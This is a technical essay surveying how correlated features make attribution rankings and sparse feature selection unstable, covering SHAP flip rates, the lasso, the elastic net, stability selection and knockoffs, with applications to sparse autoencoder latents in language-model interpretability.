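Caraker and colleagues checked their proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and it assumes only the Rashomon property. They acknowledge that a single fixed ranking trivially fails to match models whose rankings conflict. The practical questions are when the Rashomon property holds and how often retraining reverses the order of two features.

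### Where symmetry comes in

Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is r. Swapping the two columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the models 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂ have the same expected loss. The first model gives more credit to x₁, and the second gives more to x₂. Any class of models that contains both has the Rashomon property for these two features.

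That argument does not depend on correlation, but correlation does reduce the error of lopsided models. The squared error of either lopsided model is 0.08(1 − r), which is 0.08 at r = 0 and 0.004 at r = 0.95. Many more lopsided models therefore count as nearly optimal when the features are correlated.

Two such models may exist without training ever finding both. Caraker and colleagues address this with a second argument. If training is random and treats the features alike, each order is equally likely, so any fixed ranking is wrong for half of the models. This assumes that exact ties have probability zero, for which they give only an informal argument. Training also isn't always random. When they switched off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a popular library for building ensembles of decision trees, all 50 seeds produced the same ranking.

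Exact symmetry is a much stronger condition than high correlation. The regression formulas from the previous section show the difference. With 100 inputs and a noise standard deviation of 1, two independent samples put the features in opposite orders this often:

| True difference in weights | r = 0 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 47% |
| 1 | 0% | 11% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.2% |

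In the last row the Rashomon property still holds, because some samples do reverse the order, but a researcher would rarely see it happen.

Real data show the same pattern. In a dataset of breast cancer measurements, a tumour's "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and Caraker and colleagues found a flip rate of 48%. Another pair in that dataset has a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its flip rate was 2%. In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age matters about three times as much, and no correlated pair was unstable.

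It is less clear how large a difference in importance is enough. Caraker and colleagues ran two simulations at r = 0.9 in which the true weights differed by 0.2. The flip rate was 48% in one and zero in the other.

### Fixed models and retrained autoencoders

The theorem compares separately trained models and does not imply that attribution within one of them is undetermined. Méloux and colleagues note that the causal effect of a component in a given network, for a fixed input and corruption, is identifiable and can be computed exactly.

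Caraker and colleagues sometimes write as if the theorem proved more than it does. They conclude that a fairness audit based on SHAP is a coin flip when the protected characteristic has a correlated proxy. That can be true of an audit meant to describe every model a training procedure might produce, but not of an audit of one deployed model. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) even treat differences between explanations as a useful way to tell similarly accurate models apart when choosing which one to deploy.

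Other work studies the whole class of models. *EvoXplain* (2025) treats an explanation as a property of a model class under repeated training, and *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a method that reports the range of a feature's importance across a Rashomon set. For work like this, the theorem's conflict is an obstacle to publishing a single ranking.

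Input features keep their identities when a model is retrained, but attention heads and latents don't. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves a transformer's output exactly the same, so "head 3" in one model has no particular relation to "head 3" in another. Caraker and colleagues trained ten small transformers on simple stories and compared how they ranked their components. Agreement was 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings, and each of the four heads in the first layer ranked first in at least one model. Agreement was 0.993 for fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, whose heads keep their positions because fine-tuning starts from existing weights. We would expect low agreement between models trained from scratch even if all ten had learned the same mechanism in differently numbered heads.

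The latents of a sparse autoencoder have the same symmetry. Matching them between runs removes the arbitrary numbering, but the theorem then applies to a pair of latents only if several other conditions hold. Both latents need a counterpart in the other autoencoder. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, 42% of latents had one, so if matches were independent, only about 18% of pairs would meet this condition. The two autoencoders should be about equally good at reconstruction and equally sparse. Attribution must rank the matched pair in opposite orders, and the matching must be reliable enough to rule out a reversal caused by swapping the two latents by mistake.

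The symmetry argument is also harder to make for latents. If only the autoencoder changes, the language model still responds to its own activations in the same way. Perfectly matched latents, which have the same direction and the same activations, therefore have the same ablation effect, so their ranking by that effect cannot reverse between autoencoders.

Rankings can still reverse when latents match imperfectly across runs. Suppose the output depends only on the activations along latent A's direction, and ablating A changes it by 1.0. Ablating a counterpart with a cosine of 0.7 and the same activations would change it by 0.7. If latent B scores 0.8 in both runs, it ranks below A in the first and above A's counterpart in the second. The loose match causes this reversal, which would happen even if A and B were uncorrelated.

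### How often rankings flip

The paper's most prominent number is the share of public datasets with unstable attributions, 52 of 77 (68%). For each dataset, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and computed SHAP values on a fixed set of examples. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the less common ranking of the two appeared in at least three of the 20 models.

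They call 68% a conservative lower bound, since 20 models will often miss a pair whose less common order has a true probability of 10%. But the rule also produces false alarms. If the true probability is 5%, a pair has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and a dataset with ten such independent pairs has a 54% chance of counting as unstable. These false alarms probably help explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

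The survey also has no comparison group of uncorrelated pairs, but another experiment in the paper does, using features computed from simulated time series. Pairs of features from the same series flipped 9% of the time on average, while pairs from series in different groups flipped 14%. Retraining evidently flips many pairs for reasons other than correlation.

The breast cancer dataset has 30 features, which form 435 pairs. A pair counts as unstable if its flip rate exceeds 10%. When each of 50 models had its own split into training and test data, 37% of the pairs were unstable. When the models shared one split and differed only in their seed, 23% were unstable. Caraker and colleagues attribute the gap to the changing test sets, but the training data changed too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

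The choice of score also affects stability. On the same dataset, 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss in performance. The feature correlations are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Caraker and colleagues attribute it to the higher variance of the permutation scores.

For neural networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable across 20 trained networks. The SHAP values were estimated from random samples, so the experimenters also repeated the estimate 20 times on one fixed network. Only 11% of pairs were unstable in that test, or 4% with a larger sample, which is good evidence that most of the instability came from retraining. The results are weaker evidence that correlation caused the instability, because only about 301 of the 435 pairs lie within the paper's correlated groups,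 so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs must fall outside them.

The language-model experiment is the least convincing. It used DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, and scored each token by how much attention it received. When the experimenters added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies, 88% of neighbouring token pairs were unstable. Across five copies that had been fine-tuned, 14.5% were unstable. The 88% figure mainly reflects the effect of adding that much noise, so the 14.5% figure is the better guide to retraining. Caraker and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and say that a theorem for attention would need different definitions.

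*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists near-optimal decision trees directly instead of sampling them by retraining. It compares the feature ranking from the best tree with the ranking from about 10,000 good ones. The rank correlation was −0.22 on a banking dataset, so the best tree was a poor guide to the others, but it was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of correlated features either, but they show that the problem isn't limited to XGBoost or SHAP.

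### How unequal the credit is

Caraker and colleagues also predict how unevenly a model divides credit between correlated features. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, adds trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses x₁, it also removes part of what x₂ could have explained. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), argues that this concentrates credit on whichever feature happened to be used first.

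Once x₁ is known, a share 1 − r² of the variance of x₂ remains. The derivation assumes that the trees split on the two features in proportion to 1 and 1 − r², and that credit is proportional to the number of splits. The first feature should then get 1/(1 − r²) times as much credit as the second. The measured split ratios are quite different:

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 5.26 |
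| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

The prediction is too low for weakly correlated features and far too high for strongly correlated ones. In the deepest trees, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the ratio by only 12%, so most of the imbalance has some other cause. A corrected formula accounts for a single split capturing only about 64% of a normally distributed feature's variance. It predicts a ratio of 2.06 at r = 0.9, close to the result for trees of depth 1, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't fit trees of depth 10.

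For the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, the paper predicts an infinite ratio. It says that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, at any positive correlation. The symmetric example y = x₁ + x₂ shows that this is false. With unlimited data, the lasso chooses b₁ and b₂ to minimise

½E[(y − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂)²] + λ(|b₁| + |b₂|)

where λ is the penalty. When both weights are positive, the minimum satisfies two equations:

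(1 − b₁) + r(1 − b₂) = λ

r(1 − b₁) + (1 − b₂) = λ

Subtracting one from the other gives (1 − r)(b₂ − b₁) = 0, so the weights are equal whenever r is below 1. Each is

b = 1 − λ/(1 + r)

With r = 0.9 and λ = 0.19, both features get a weight of 0.9. Both weights reach zero together at λ = 1 + r, so when r < 1, no penalty makes the lasso keep one feature and drop the other. When r = 1, the lasso can put all the weight on one feature, but every other way of dividing the same total is equally good.

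The Lean proofs don't establish the claim, because Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and the assumption about the lasso is false. The core theorem is unaffected because it requires only that two models rank the features in opposite orders. The lasso can still produce such models when fitted to finite samples, where chance differences between the features determine which one it drops.

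## Selecting a few features: the lasso, the elastic net and stability selection

Researchers often use the lasso to choose which of a language model's features to include in an explanation. They train a sparse probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's latents or neurons and gives most of them a weight of zero. The features with non-zero weights become the explanation. The penalty that produces the zeros also makes this selection sensitive to correlation, because once one of two correlated features has a weight, the other adds little to the prediction.

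### Sparse probes as short lists

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) built probes for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each question, they ran Gemma-2-9B on up to 1,024 labelled examples and recorded the autoencoder latents at the last token. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. Sparse probing is also one of the tests in SAEBench, which *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the standard benchmark for autoencoders.

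These probes are attractive because people can read them, but they did not improve accuracy overall when Kantamneni and colleagues added them to ordinary methods. The selected latents can also seem unrelated to the task. For detecting the phrase "living room", the eight latents with the largest mean differences included one described as "mentions of living rooms" and another that seemed to respond to materials for scientific experiments. A probe that used only the "mentions of living rooms" latent did slightly better on a deliberately altered test set than a probe that used all eight.

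A probe's accuracy is not much help in deciding which latents to name. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports no difference in performance between a lasso penalty and a squared penalty. A squared penalty leaves nearly every weight nonzero, so a lasso probe can use a dozen latents while an equally good probe with a squared penalty uses thousands.

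Correlated latents tend to pass the first filter together because it evaluates each latent separately. Autoencoders may also learn near-duplicate latents. In experiments on synthetic data, *Position* (2025) found that an autoencoder with twice as many latents as there were true features learned several good matches for each feature. If such latents fire together, the lasso has to divide the weight among them.

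### How the lasso chooses between two features

Take two features, A and B, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r. Their covariances with the target are c₁ and c₂, with c₁ larger. As in the last section, the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|b₁| + |b₂|), where λ is the penalty.

Suppose B starts with a weight of zero. If c₁ is above λ, A's weight is c₁ − λ, and the part of the target that A leaves unexplained has a covariance of c₂ − r(c₁ − λ) with B. B gets a positive weight only if this exceeds λ, so the lasso drops B when

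c₂ ≤ λ(1 − r) + r·c₁

With c₁ = 1 and λ = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.65 at r = 0.5 and 0.965 at r = 0.95. In the second case, B can be 96% as good a predictor as A and still get no weight. (If c₂ is very low, below r(c₁ − λ) − λ, B returns with a negative weight as a correction to A.)

The table shows what happens at r = 0.95 as c₂ changes and everything else stays fixed.

| c₂ | Weight of A | Weight of B |
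|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.02 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 1.04 | 0 | 0.74 |

An 8% change in one covariance is enough to replace A with B. At r = 0.5, c₂ would have to rise from 0.65 to 1.70 to have the same effect.

Sampling error can easily produce the smaller change. Suppose A and B are equally useful, with true covariances of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 inputs, the lasso selects only one of them in almost no samples at r = 0.5, about a quarter at r = 0.95 and about 62% at r = 0.99. Either feature is equally likely to be the one selected. With 1,000 inputs, the figure for r = 0.99 falls to about 12%. This instability therefore comes from small samples and correlation together, and more data will remove it unless the correlation is nearly perfect. Logistic probes have no simple formula like this, but the same mechanism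 applies.

### When the lasso keeps a feature that does nothing

More data don't cure another problem. Let S be the set of features with real effects, β_S their true weights and Σ the table of correlations. For the lasso to recover S reliably, every feature k outside S has to satisfy the irrepresentable condition:

|Σ_kS Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)| < 1

To check the condition, one regresses feature k on the features in S, multiplies each coefficient by the sign of the corresponding feature's true weight, and adds up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) describes the condition as sufficient and almost necessary.

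In an example with three features, the output is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and x₃ has no effect but has the same correlation with each of the others. If that correlation is 0.6, the two correlations add up to 1.2 and the condition fails. With unlimited data and x₃ left out, the lasso would give x₁ and x₂ a weight of 1 − λ each, which leaves λ(x₁ + x₂) unexplained. This remainder has a covariance of 1.2λ with x₃, which is more than λ, so the lasso gives x₃ a weight too.

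At λ = 0.3, the weights are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.21. A smaller penalty shrinks the third weight without removing it, and a larger one makes the error worse. For any λ from 0.7 up to 1.2, the lasso selects only x₃, because x₃ has the highest covariance with the output. A broad latent that fires alongside two narrower ones could be wrongly selected in the same way. Repeating the probe on new prompts would not reveal the mistake, since the lasso would select x₃ nearly every time.

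### What the elastic net changes

The elastic net adds a squared penalty, (μ/2)(b₁² + b₂²), to the lasso. *Elastic Representation* (2025) explains why this favours sharing. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same total as weights of 1 and 0, but a smaller sum of squares. When A and B both have positive weights, the difference between them is

b₁ − b₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − r + μ)

For c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.98 and r = 0.95, the lasso gives weights of 0.55 and 0.15, while the elastic net with μ = 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.26. The value of c₂ below which B gets zero weight falls from 0.965 to 0.74. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, call this the grouping effect, because strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together.

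The elastic net makes it more likely that two highly correlated features are both selected but, like ridge regression, does not make their ranking more repeatable.

A drawback of the elastic net is that it selects more features than the lasso. Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing Linear Prediction Models using Autoencoder*, predicted hospital readmission after heart failure from 3,338 features of patients' records. The lasso kept 550 of them and the elastic net 753. The elastic net's weights were steadier, though. Over 500 bootstrap samples, 21 of its top 50 features had weights clearly different from zero, compared with three of the lasso's top 50.

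A steadier method can still select different features from one sample to the next. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) compared lists of the top 100 diagnosis codes for predicting opioid use disorder. Elastic net lists from different bootstrap samples had an average Jaccard index of 0.69, meaning they shared about 82 codes. Lists based on SHAP values from boosted trees shared about 87. The study suggests that correlated codes explain the elastic net's lower score. This is plausible, but a comparison between methods can't establish it.

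Whether a longer list is a drawback depends on its purpose. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, distinguish "grouping selection", which keeps all the useful members of a correlated group, from "exclusive selection", which keeps only some. Their method is exclusive. It first ranks the features, taking correlation into account, then multiplies each feature's penalty by 1 − 1/rank, so the top feature has no penalty. This makes the lasso's choice less arbitrary, but they acknowledge that the method's accuracy depends on the initial ranking.

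The squared penalty can sometimes remove a feature that has no effect. *2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) works out when this is possible if the relevant features are uncorrelated. A no-effect feature that fails the irrepresentable condition can be removed only if its covariance with the output is smaller than λ, which can happen when its links to different relevant features offset each other. In the three-feature example, x₃ has a covariance of 1.2 with the output, so no squared penalty will exclude it at any λ small enough to keep x₁ and x₂. When the relevant features are correlated, the squared penalty can make things worse. In one of the paper's examples, the quantity that has to stay below 1 rises steadily from 1.33 towards 38 as the penalty grows.

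### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed repeating the selection on random parts of the data and keeping the features that come up often:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso, or any other selection method, on that half and note which features it selects.
3. Repeat this many times. They suggest that 100 is enough.
4. Keep each feature whose selection frequency reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

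They tested stability selection on 115 samples of bacteria, with the activity of 4,088 genes as the features and vitamin production as the target. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, so that only those six could carry information. A lasso with its penalty set by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

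The method comes with a bound on mistakes. If there are p features, each run selects q of them on average and the threshold is π, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q²/(p(2π − 1))

With p = 1,000, q = 50 and π = 0.6, this is 12.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brings it down to 3.1.

The bound comes from considering splits of the data into two halves. A feature selected in at least 60% of all half-samples must be selected in both halves of at least 20% of the splits, since 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If each run selects a given no-effect feature with probability 50/1,000 = 0.05, both halves of a given split select it with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, because the halves are independent. The probability that this happens in at least 20% of the splits is therefore at most 0.0025/0.2 = 0.0125, so 1,000 such features give at most 12.5 false selections on average.

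This assumes that the lasso does at least as well as random guessing, which is a mild assumption, and that it treats the features with no effect as interchangeable, so that each is equally likely to be selected. Latents are unlikely to satisfy the second assumption, because some fire far more often than others and some are much more closely correlated with the features that do have an effect.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove the second assumption. They always analyse both halves of each split, and they bound the number of rarely selected features that are kept, rather than the number of no-effect features. In the example above, stability selection keeps on average at most a quarter as many features with below-average selection probability as a single run does. But the lasso can often select a feature that has no effect. Feature x₃ is on almost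 every list, so this guarantee does not cover it.

In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie and colleagues simulated 100 observations of 1,000 features. Five features had real effects, and ten others had none but were correlated with those five. Stability selection chose the ten in 47% of half-samples on average, nearly as often as the four weaker real features (56%). Adding random noise to the features before each run reduced the rate for those ten to 9% or less, because on average the noise acts like a penalty on the squared coefficients. In this simulation, an elastic net without the noise also excluded them.

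Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest another remedy, the randomised lasso, which changes the penalty on each feature at random in every run. In their three-feature example, x₃ was then selected far less often, and the other two features were selected in nearly every run. Knockoffs instead control false selections by comparing each feature with a synthetic copy.

The bound also depends on which steps the researcher resamples. If a probe selects 16 latents from an autoencoder with 16,384, and each half-sample goes through the whole procedure, including the first filter, the bound at a threshold of 0.6 is 0.08 false selections. If the researcher instead filters down to 128 latents once, using all the data, and resamples only the lasso step, p is 128 and the bound is 10, which doesn't include errors from the filtering step.

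Some software counts selections in a way that makes the bound useless. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) marks a feature as selected when its importance is above the run's median, so a run can select half of all features. With q = p/2 and a threshold of 0.6, the bound is 1.25p false selections, which is more than the number of features.

Finally, the observations have to be independent, which prompts written from a handful of templates are not. If the same template appears in both halves, a latent that responds to the template's wording will look reliable. *ESSI* (2026), which selects latents for visual concepts, avoids a similar problem by keeping all patches of an image on the same side of its test split.

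### Splitting the vote

Stability selection can also discard a feature because it has a good substitute. Suppose A and B are interchangeable and the lasso selects exactly one of them in every run, each half of the time. Both have a selection frequency of 0.5 and miss a threshold of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would admit them, but the bound on false selections is infinite at that threshold. If the lasso selected one of ten interchangeable features in each run, their average selection frequency would be 0.1.

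"Half of the time" is an average over many datasets, and A's selection frequency in a single dataset can be quite different. Chance usually makes one of the two features slightly better in a given dataset, and part of that advantage carries over to every half-sample. For an interchangeable pair, the advantage varies about as much between full datasets as it does between half-samples of one dataset, so A's selection frequency is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

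With a threshold of 0.6, both features therefore fall below the threshold in about 20% of datasets. In the other 80%, one of them passes, and either is equally likely to be the one that does. With a threshold of 0.9, both fall below it in about 80% of datasets. A researcher who sees a selection frequency of 0.85 for A can't assume that a new set of prompts would also favour A. Nouraie and colleagues point out in *2D Stability Selection* that resampling one dataset does not by itself guarantee stability across new ones.

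Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that vote splitting can put features in the wrong order. In their model, the output depends on a hidden variable and on a slightly less important feature. The researcher observes that feature directly but has only two noisy copies of the hidden variable. As the penalty falls, the first two features to get a nonzero weight are usually one copy and the less important feature. If each run selects those two, the average selection frequency tends to 0.5 for each copy and to 1 for the less important feature, which therefore ranks first.

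The theorem covers a narrow case, in which the copies become almost identical as the sample grows. This fits the earlier calculation, where at a fixed correlation below 1, enough data let both features in. Their simulation shows that vote splitting also happens in less extreme conditions. It has 200 observations of 100 features:

- ten proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden variable whose weight is 1.5
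- ten weaker features, with weights from 1 down to 0.32
- 80 features with no effect

Over 1,000 repetitions, stability selection tended to leave out the proxies and select the weaker features. For most list lengths, it predicted the output less accurately than the lasso alone. It also had the highest stability score for most list lengths, because it left out the proxies and the choice of proxy was the part of the list that varied most. Comparing methods only on stability would have favoured the one that missed the most important variable.

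### Counting clusters instead of features

Faletto and Bien address this by counting selections for clusters of correlated features. A cluster's selection frequency is the share of half-samples in which the lasso selects at least one of its members. For the pair A and B this frequency is 1, so the pair passes any threshold. The researcher can then represent the cluster by the simple average of its members, an average weighted by how often the lasso selected each one, or the most frequently selected member alone.

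In the simulation, the version that keeps one member per cluster predicted better and was more stable than the lasso. The versions that average the members did better still on both, partly because averaging avoids having to choose one member. Shah and Samworth's bound also applies to clusters in place of features.

The method takes the clusters as an input, and the simulation supplied the correct ones. With real data, the researcher has to estimate them. For 1,000 genetic variants in 1,058 plants, Faletto and Bien joined variants with a correlation above 0.5, and the version with weighted averages gave the best predictions of flowering time. If A is correlated with B, and B with C, their rule puts all three in one cluster even if A and C are only weakly correlated.

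Larger clusters are also more likely to be selected by chance because they contain more features. If the lasso picks each of ten unrelated features with no effect in 5% of runs, it picks at least one of them in about 40%. Researchers comparing clusters of different sizes should therefore check how often random clusters of the same size are selected.

*Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) examines how often the lasso selects members of a cluster together, which gives some evidence about whether the cluster makes sense. The lasso should select only one or a few members each time if they are redundant, but will sometimes select them all if they carry separate information.

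### Selection frequencies for latents

Work on autoencoder probes from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to report how often each latent is selected across samples. Kantamneni and colleagues measure how well their probes predict. *ESSI* reports the smallest number of latents that reaches 95% of the full probe's accuracy, but it uses a single held-out split, so that number may change with the split. Stability studies such as *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) vary the autoencoder's seed rather than the sample. Work on certified circuits applies repeated subsampling to circuits, not probes.

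In the closest example, from genetics, *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) predicts biological properties from readable features of DNA and RNA sequences. It tests whether the same features come up again in random subsamples and whether the model loses accuracy without a given feature. A feature can fail the second test because the model can rely on correlated features instead, and single ablations can miss backup heads for the same reason.

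The extra computation doesn't explain the gap. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that fitting the lasso to 100 half-samples takes about 25 times as much computation as one fit to the full sample when features outnumber observations, or about three times as much as ordinary cross-validation. The language model needs to process each prompt only once, because every fit can reuse the stored activations.

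Reporting frequencies for single latents and for clusters would help separate the causes of instability:

| A and B separately | At least one of them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Near 1 | A and B substitute for each other |
| Low | Low | The effect is weak or the sample is too small |
| Both near 1 | Near 1 | The selection is repeatable, though either latent may have no effect of its own |

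The second row needs care with latents because they fire rarely. A latent that fires on 1% of 1,024 prompts does so about ten times, and only about five times in a half-sample. It may get a low selection frequency just because stability selection uses half of the data at a time. Collecting more prompts would test this.

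## Controlling false discoveries among correlated latents with knockoffs

In the three-feature example, stability selection keeps x₃, which has no effect, because the lasso selects it in nearly every half-sample. Knockoffs can catch this kind of error by giving every feature a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the target. The method then selects the features that clearly score higher than their copies.

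### What counts as a false discovery

The false discovery proportion is the share of selected features that are false selections, or zero if no features are selected. The false discovery rate is the average of that proportion over repetitions of the whole analysis. A target rate of 0.1 therefore allows 10% false selections on average, but any single analysis may have a higher share.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, define a false selection by what a feature adds to the others. Feature j is null if the target Y is independent of it once all the other features are known:

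Y ⫫ xⱼ | x₋ⱼ

In a linear or logistic model where no feature is an exact function of the others, the null features are those with a true weight of zero, so x₃ is null. Latents A and B have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so both are non-null, even if their correlation of 0.95 makes them hard to separate.

If A and B are exact duplicates, neither adds information once the other is known, so both are null even if the model relies on them. A method that selects neither has made no mistake. Candès and colleagues give a similar example with x₃ = x₁ − x₂ and a target that depends on x₁ + x₂. Any two of these features determine the third, so all three are null. Adding a tiny amount of noise to x₃ makes x₁ and x₂ non-null, so which features are null can depend on a difference too small to detect in a realistic sample.

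It also depends on which candidates the researcher includes. If the analysis leaves out B, its duplicate A is no longer null.

Testing one feature at a time avoids this, but it doesn't show which latent carries information that the others lack. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) records which latents fire on each text and tests whether each one fires more often in one group of texts than in another. The procedure limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. Two duplicate latents would both pass such a test, which is reasonable for finding out whether an experiment changed what people write about.

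### How the copies work

The procedure has four steps:

1. Create a copy of every feature without looking at the target. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged.
2. Fit a model such as the lasso to the features and copies together, and compute Wⱼ, the absolute weight of feature j minus the absolute weight of its copy.
3. Find the smallest threshold t above zero at which

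   (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

   where q is the target false discovery rate.
4. Select every feature with W ≥ t.

Swapping a null feature with its copy doesn't change the distribution of the data, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many nulls have large positive ones. If 40 features have W ≥ t and three have W ≤ −t, the estimated share of false selections is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1. In the three-feature example, the copy of x₃ has the same correlations with x₁ and x₂ as x₃ does, so the lasso is as likely to select the copy as x₃ itself.

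Candès and colleagues prove that this procedure controls the false discovery rate at any sample size and for any relationship between the features and the target, provided the joint distribution of the features is known. This requirement is reasonable for latents, because researchers can run a language model on unlabelled text to collect plenty of activations from which to estimate the distribution.

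### Why correlation reduces power

A copy is useful only if the model can distinguish it from the original. For normally distributed features with variance 1, let the correlation between each feature and its copy be 1 − s, so a larger s means the copy is less similar to the original.

Take two features, A and B, with correlation r and copies Ã and B̃. The swapping condition requires Ã to have correlation r with B as well as with B̃, and B̃ to have correlation r with A. The differences A − B and Ã − B̃ then both have variance 2(1 − r), and

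covariance of A − B and Ã − B̃ = 2(1 − s) − 2r

This covariance can't be lower than −2(1 − r), so s can be at most 2(1 − r). For r above 0.5, using the largest possible gap gives each feature a correlation of 2r − 1 with its own copy:

| Correlation between A and B | Correlation between each feature and its copy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

In a regression on only latent A and its knockoff copy, a correlation of 0.9 between the two makes the standard error of the difference between their weights 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

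The largest gap also makes Ã − B̃ exactly equal to −(A − B). If the target depends on A − B, B̃ − Ã predicts it just as well with weights of the same size, so the lasso can't distinguish the real pair from the knockoff pair, even with unlimited data. In *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, Spector and Janson (2020) prove that this ambiguity can make the construction's power tend to zero for almost any choice of score when every pair of features has the same correlation, of at least 0.5, and the true weights are random. They acknowledge that real data rarely have such uniform correlations, but their simulations show large losses of power with other correlation patterns too.

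They propose choosing copies that make each feature hard to reconstruct from the other features and the copies. For A and B at r = 0.95, minimising their measure of reconstructability reduces the gap from 0.1 to about 0.06. This makes the copies more similar to the originals, but B and the two copies now leave about 7% of A's variance unexplained, up from none. Separating A from B is still difficult because B alone leaves only 9.75% unexplained.

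The simplest construction gives every feature the same gap, so one near-duplicate pair can shrink the gap for all of them. The gap can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and that eigenvalue is at most 1 − r, where r is the correlation between any two features. A single pair with a correlation of 0.99 therefore limits the gap to 0.02, and every feature has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its copy, even if it is unrelated to that pair. Candès and colleagues warn that equal gaps lead to very low power when there are many features.

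Choosing a separate gap for each feature helps, but it can make the results less stable. The usual method minimises the average correlation between features and their copies. Gimenez and Zou (2019), in *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure*, found that this method often gives some features gaps far below 10⁻¹⁰, which makes them practically impossible to select. The set of affected features varied greatly between samples from the same distribution. Gimenez and Zou propose maximising the entropy of the features and copies instead, which avoids gaps this small.

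### The 129 sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an autoencoder trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents, created equal-gap Gaussian copies of them, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 variables. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the procedure selected the 129 latents with W of at least 0.158.

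Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not, and that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false positives. The second claim is wrong because the 10% limit applies to the average proportion of false positives, not to the proportion in any one list. The threshold rule does imply that at most 11 latents had W ≤ −0.158, so the method's own estimate is at most 12 false selections among the 129.

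Even this estimate depends on the Gaussian copies substituting well for real latents. The latent with the third-highest W fires on only about 5% of the sentences and is zero on the rest, while a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the two noticeably changes the distribution of the data, so the proof no longer applies. Enkhbayar describes the copies as a Gaussian approximation in the abstract but later says the method doesn't assume normality.

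The error rate may still be close to the target. Candès and colleagues report preliminary evidence that knockoffs tolerate errors in the estimated distribution, and Spector and Janson cite later theory and simulations that agree. But Enkhbayar doesn't test this for sparse latents. One could test it by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few known latents and counting the false selections. Gimenez and Zou tested their method this way on genetic data.

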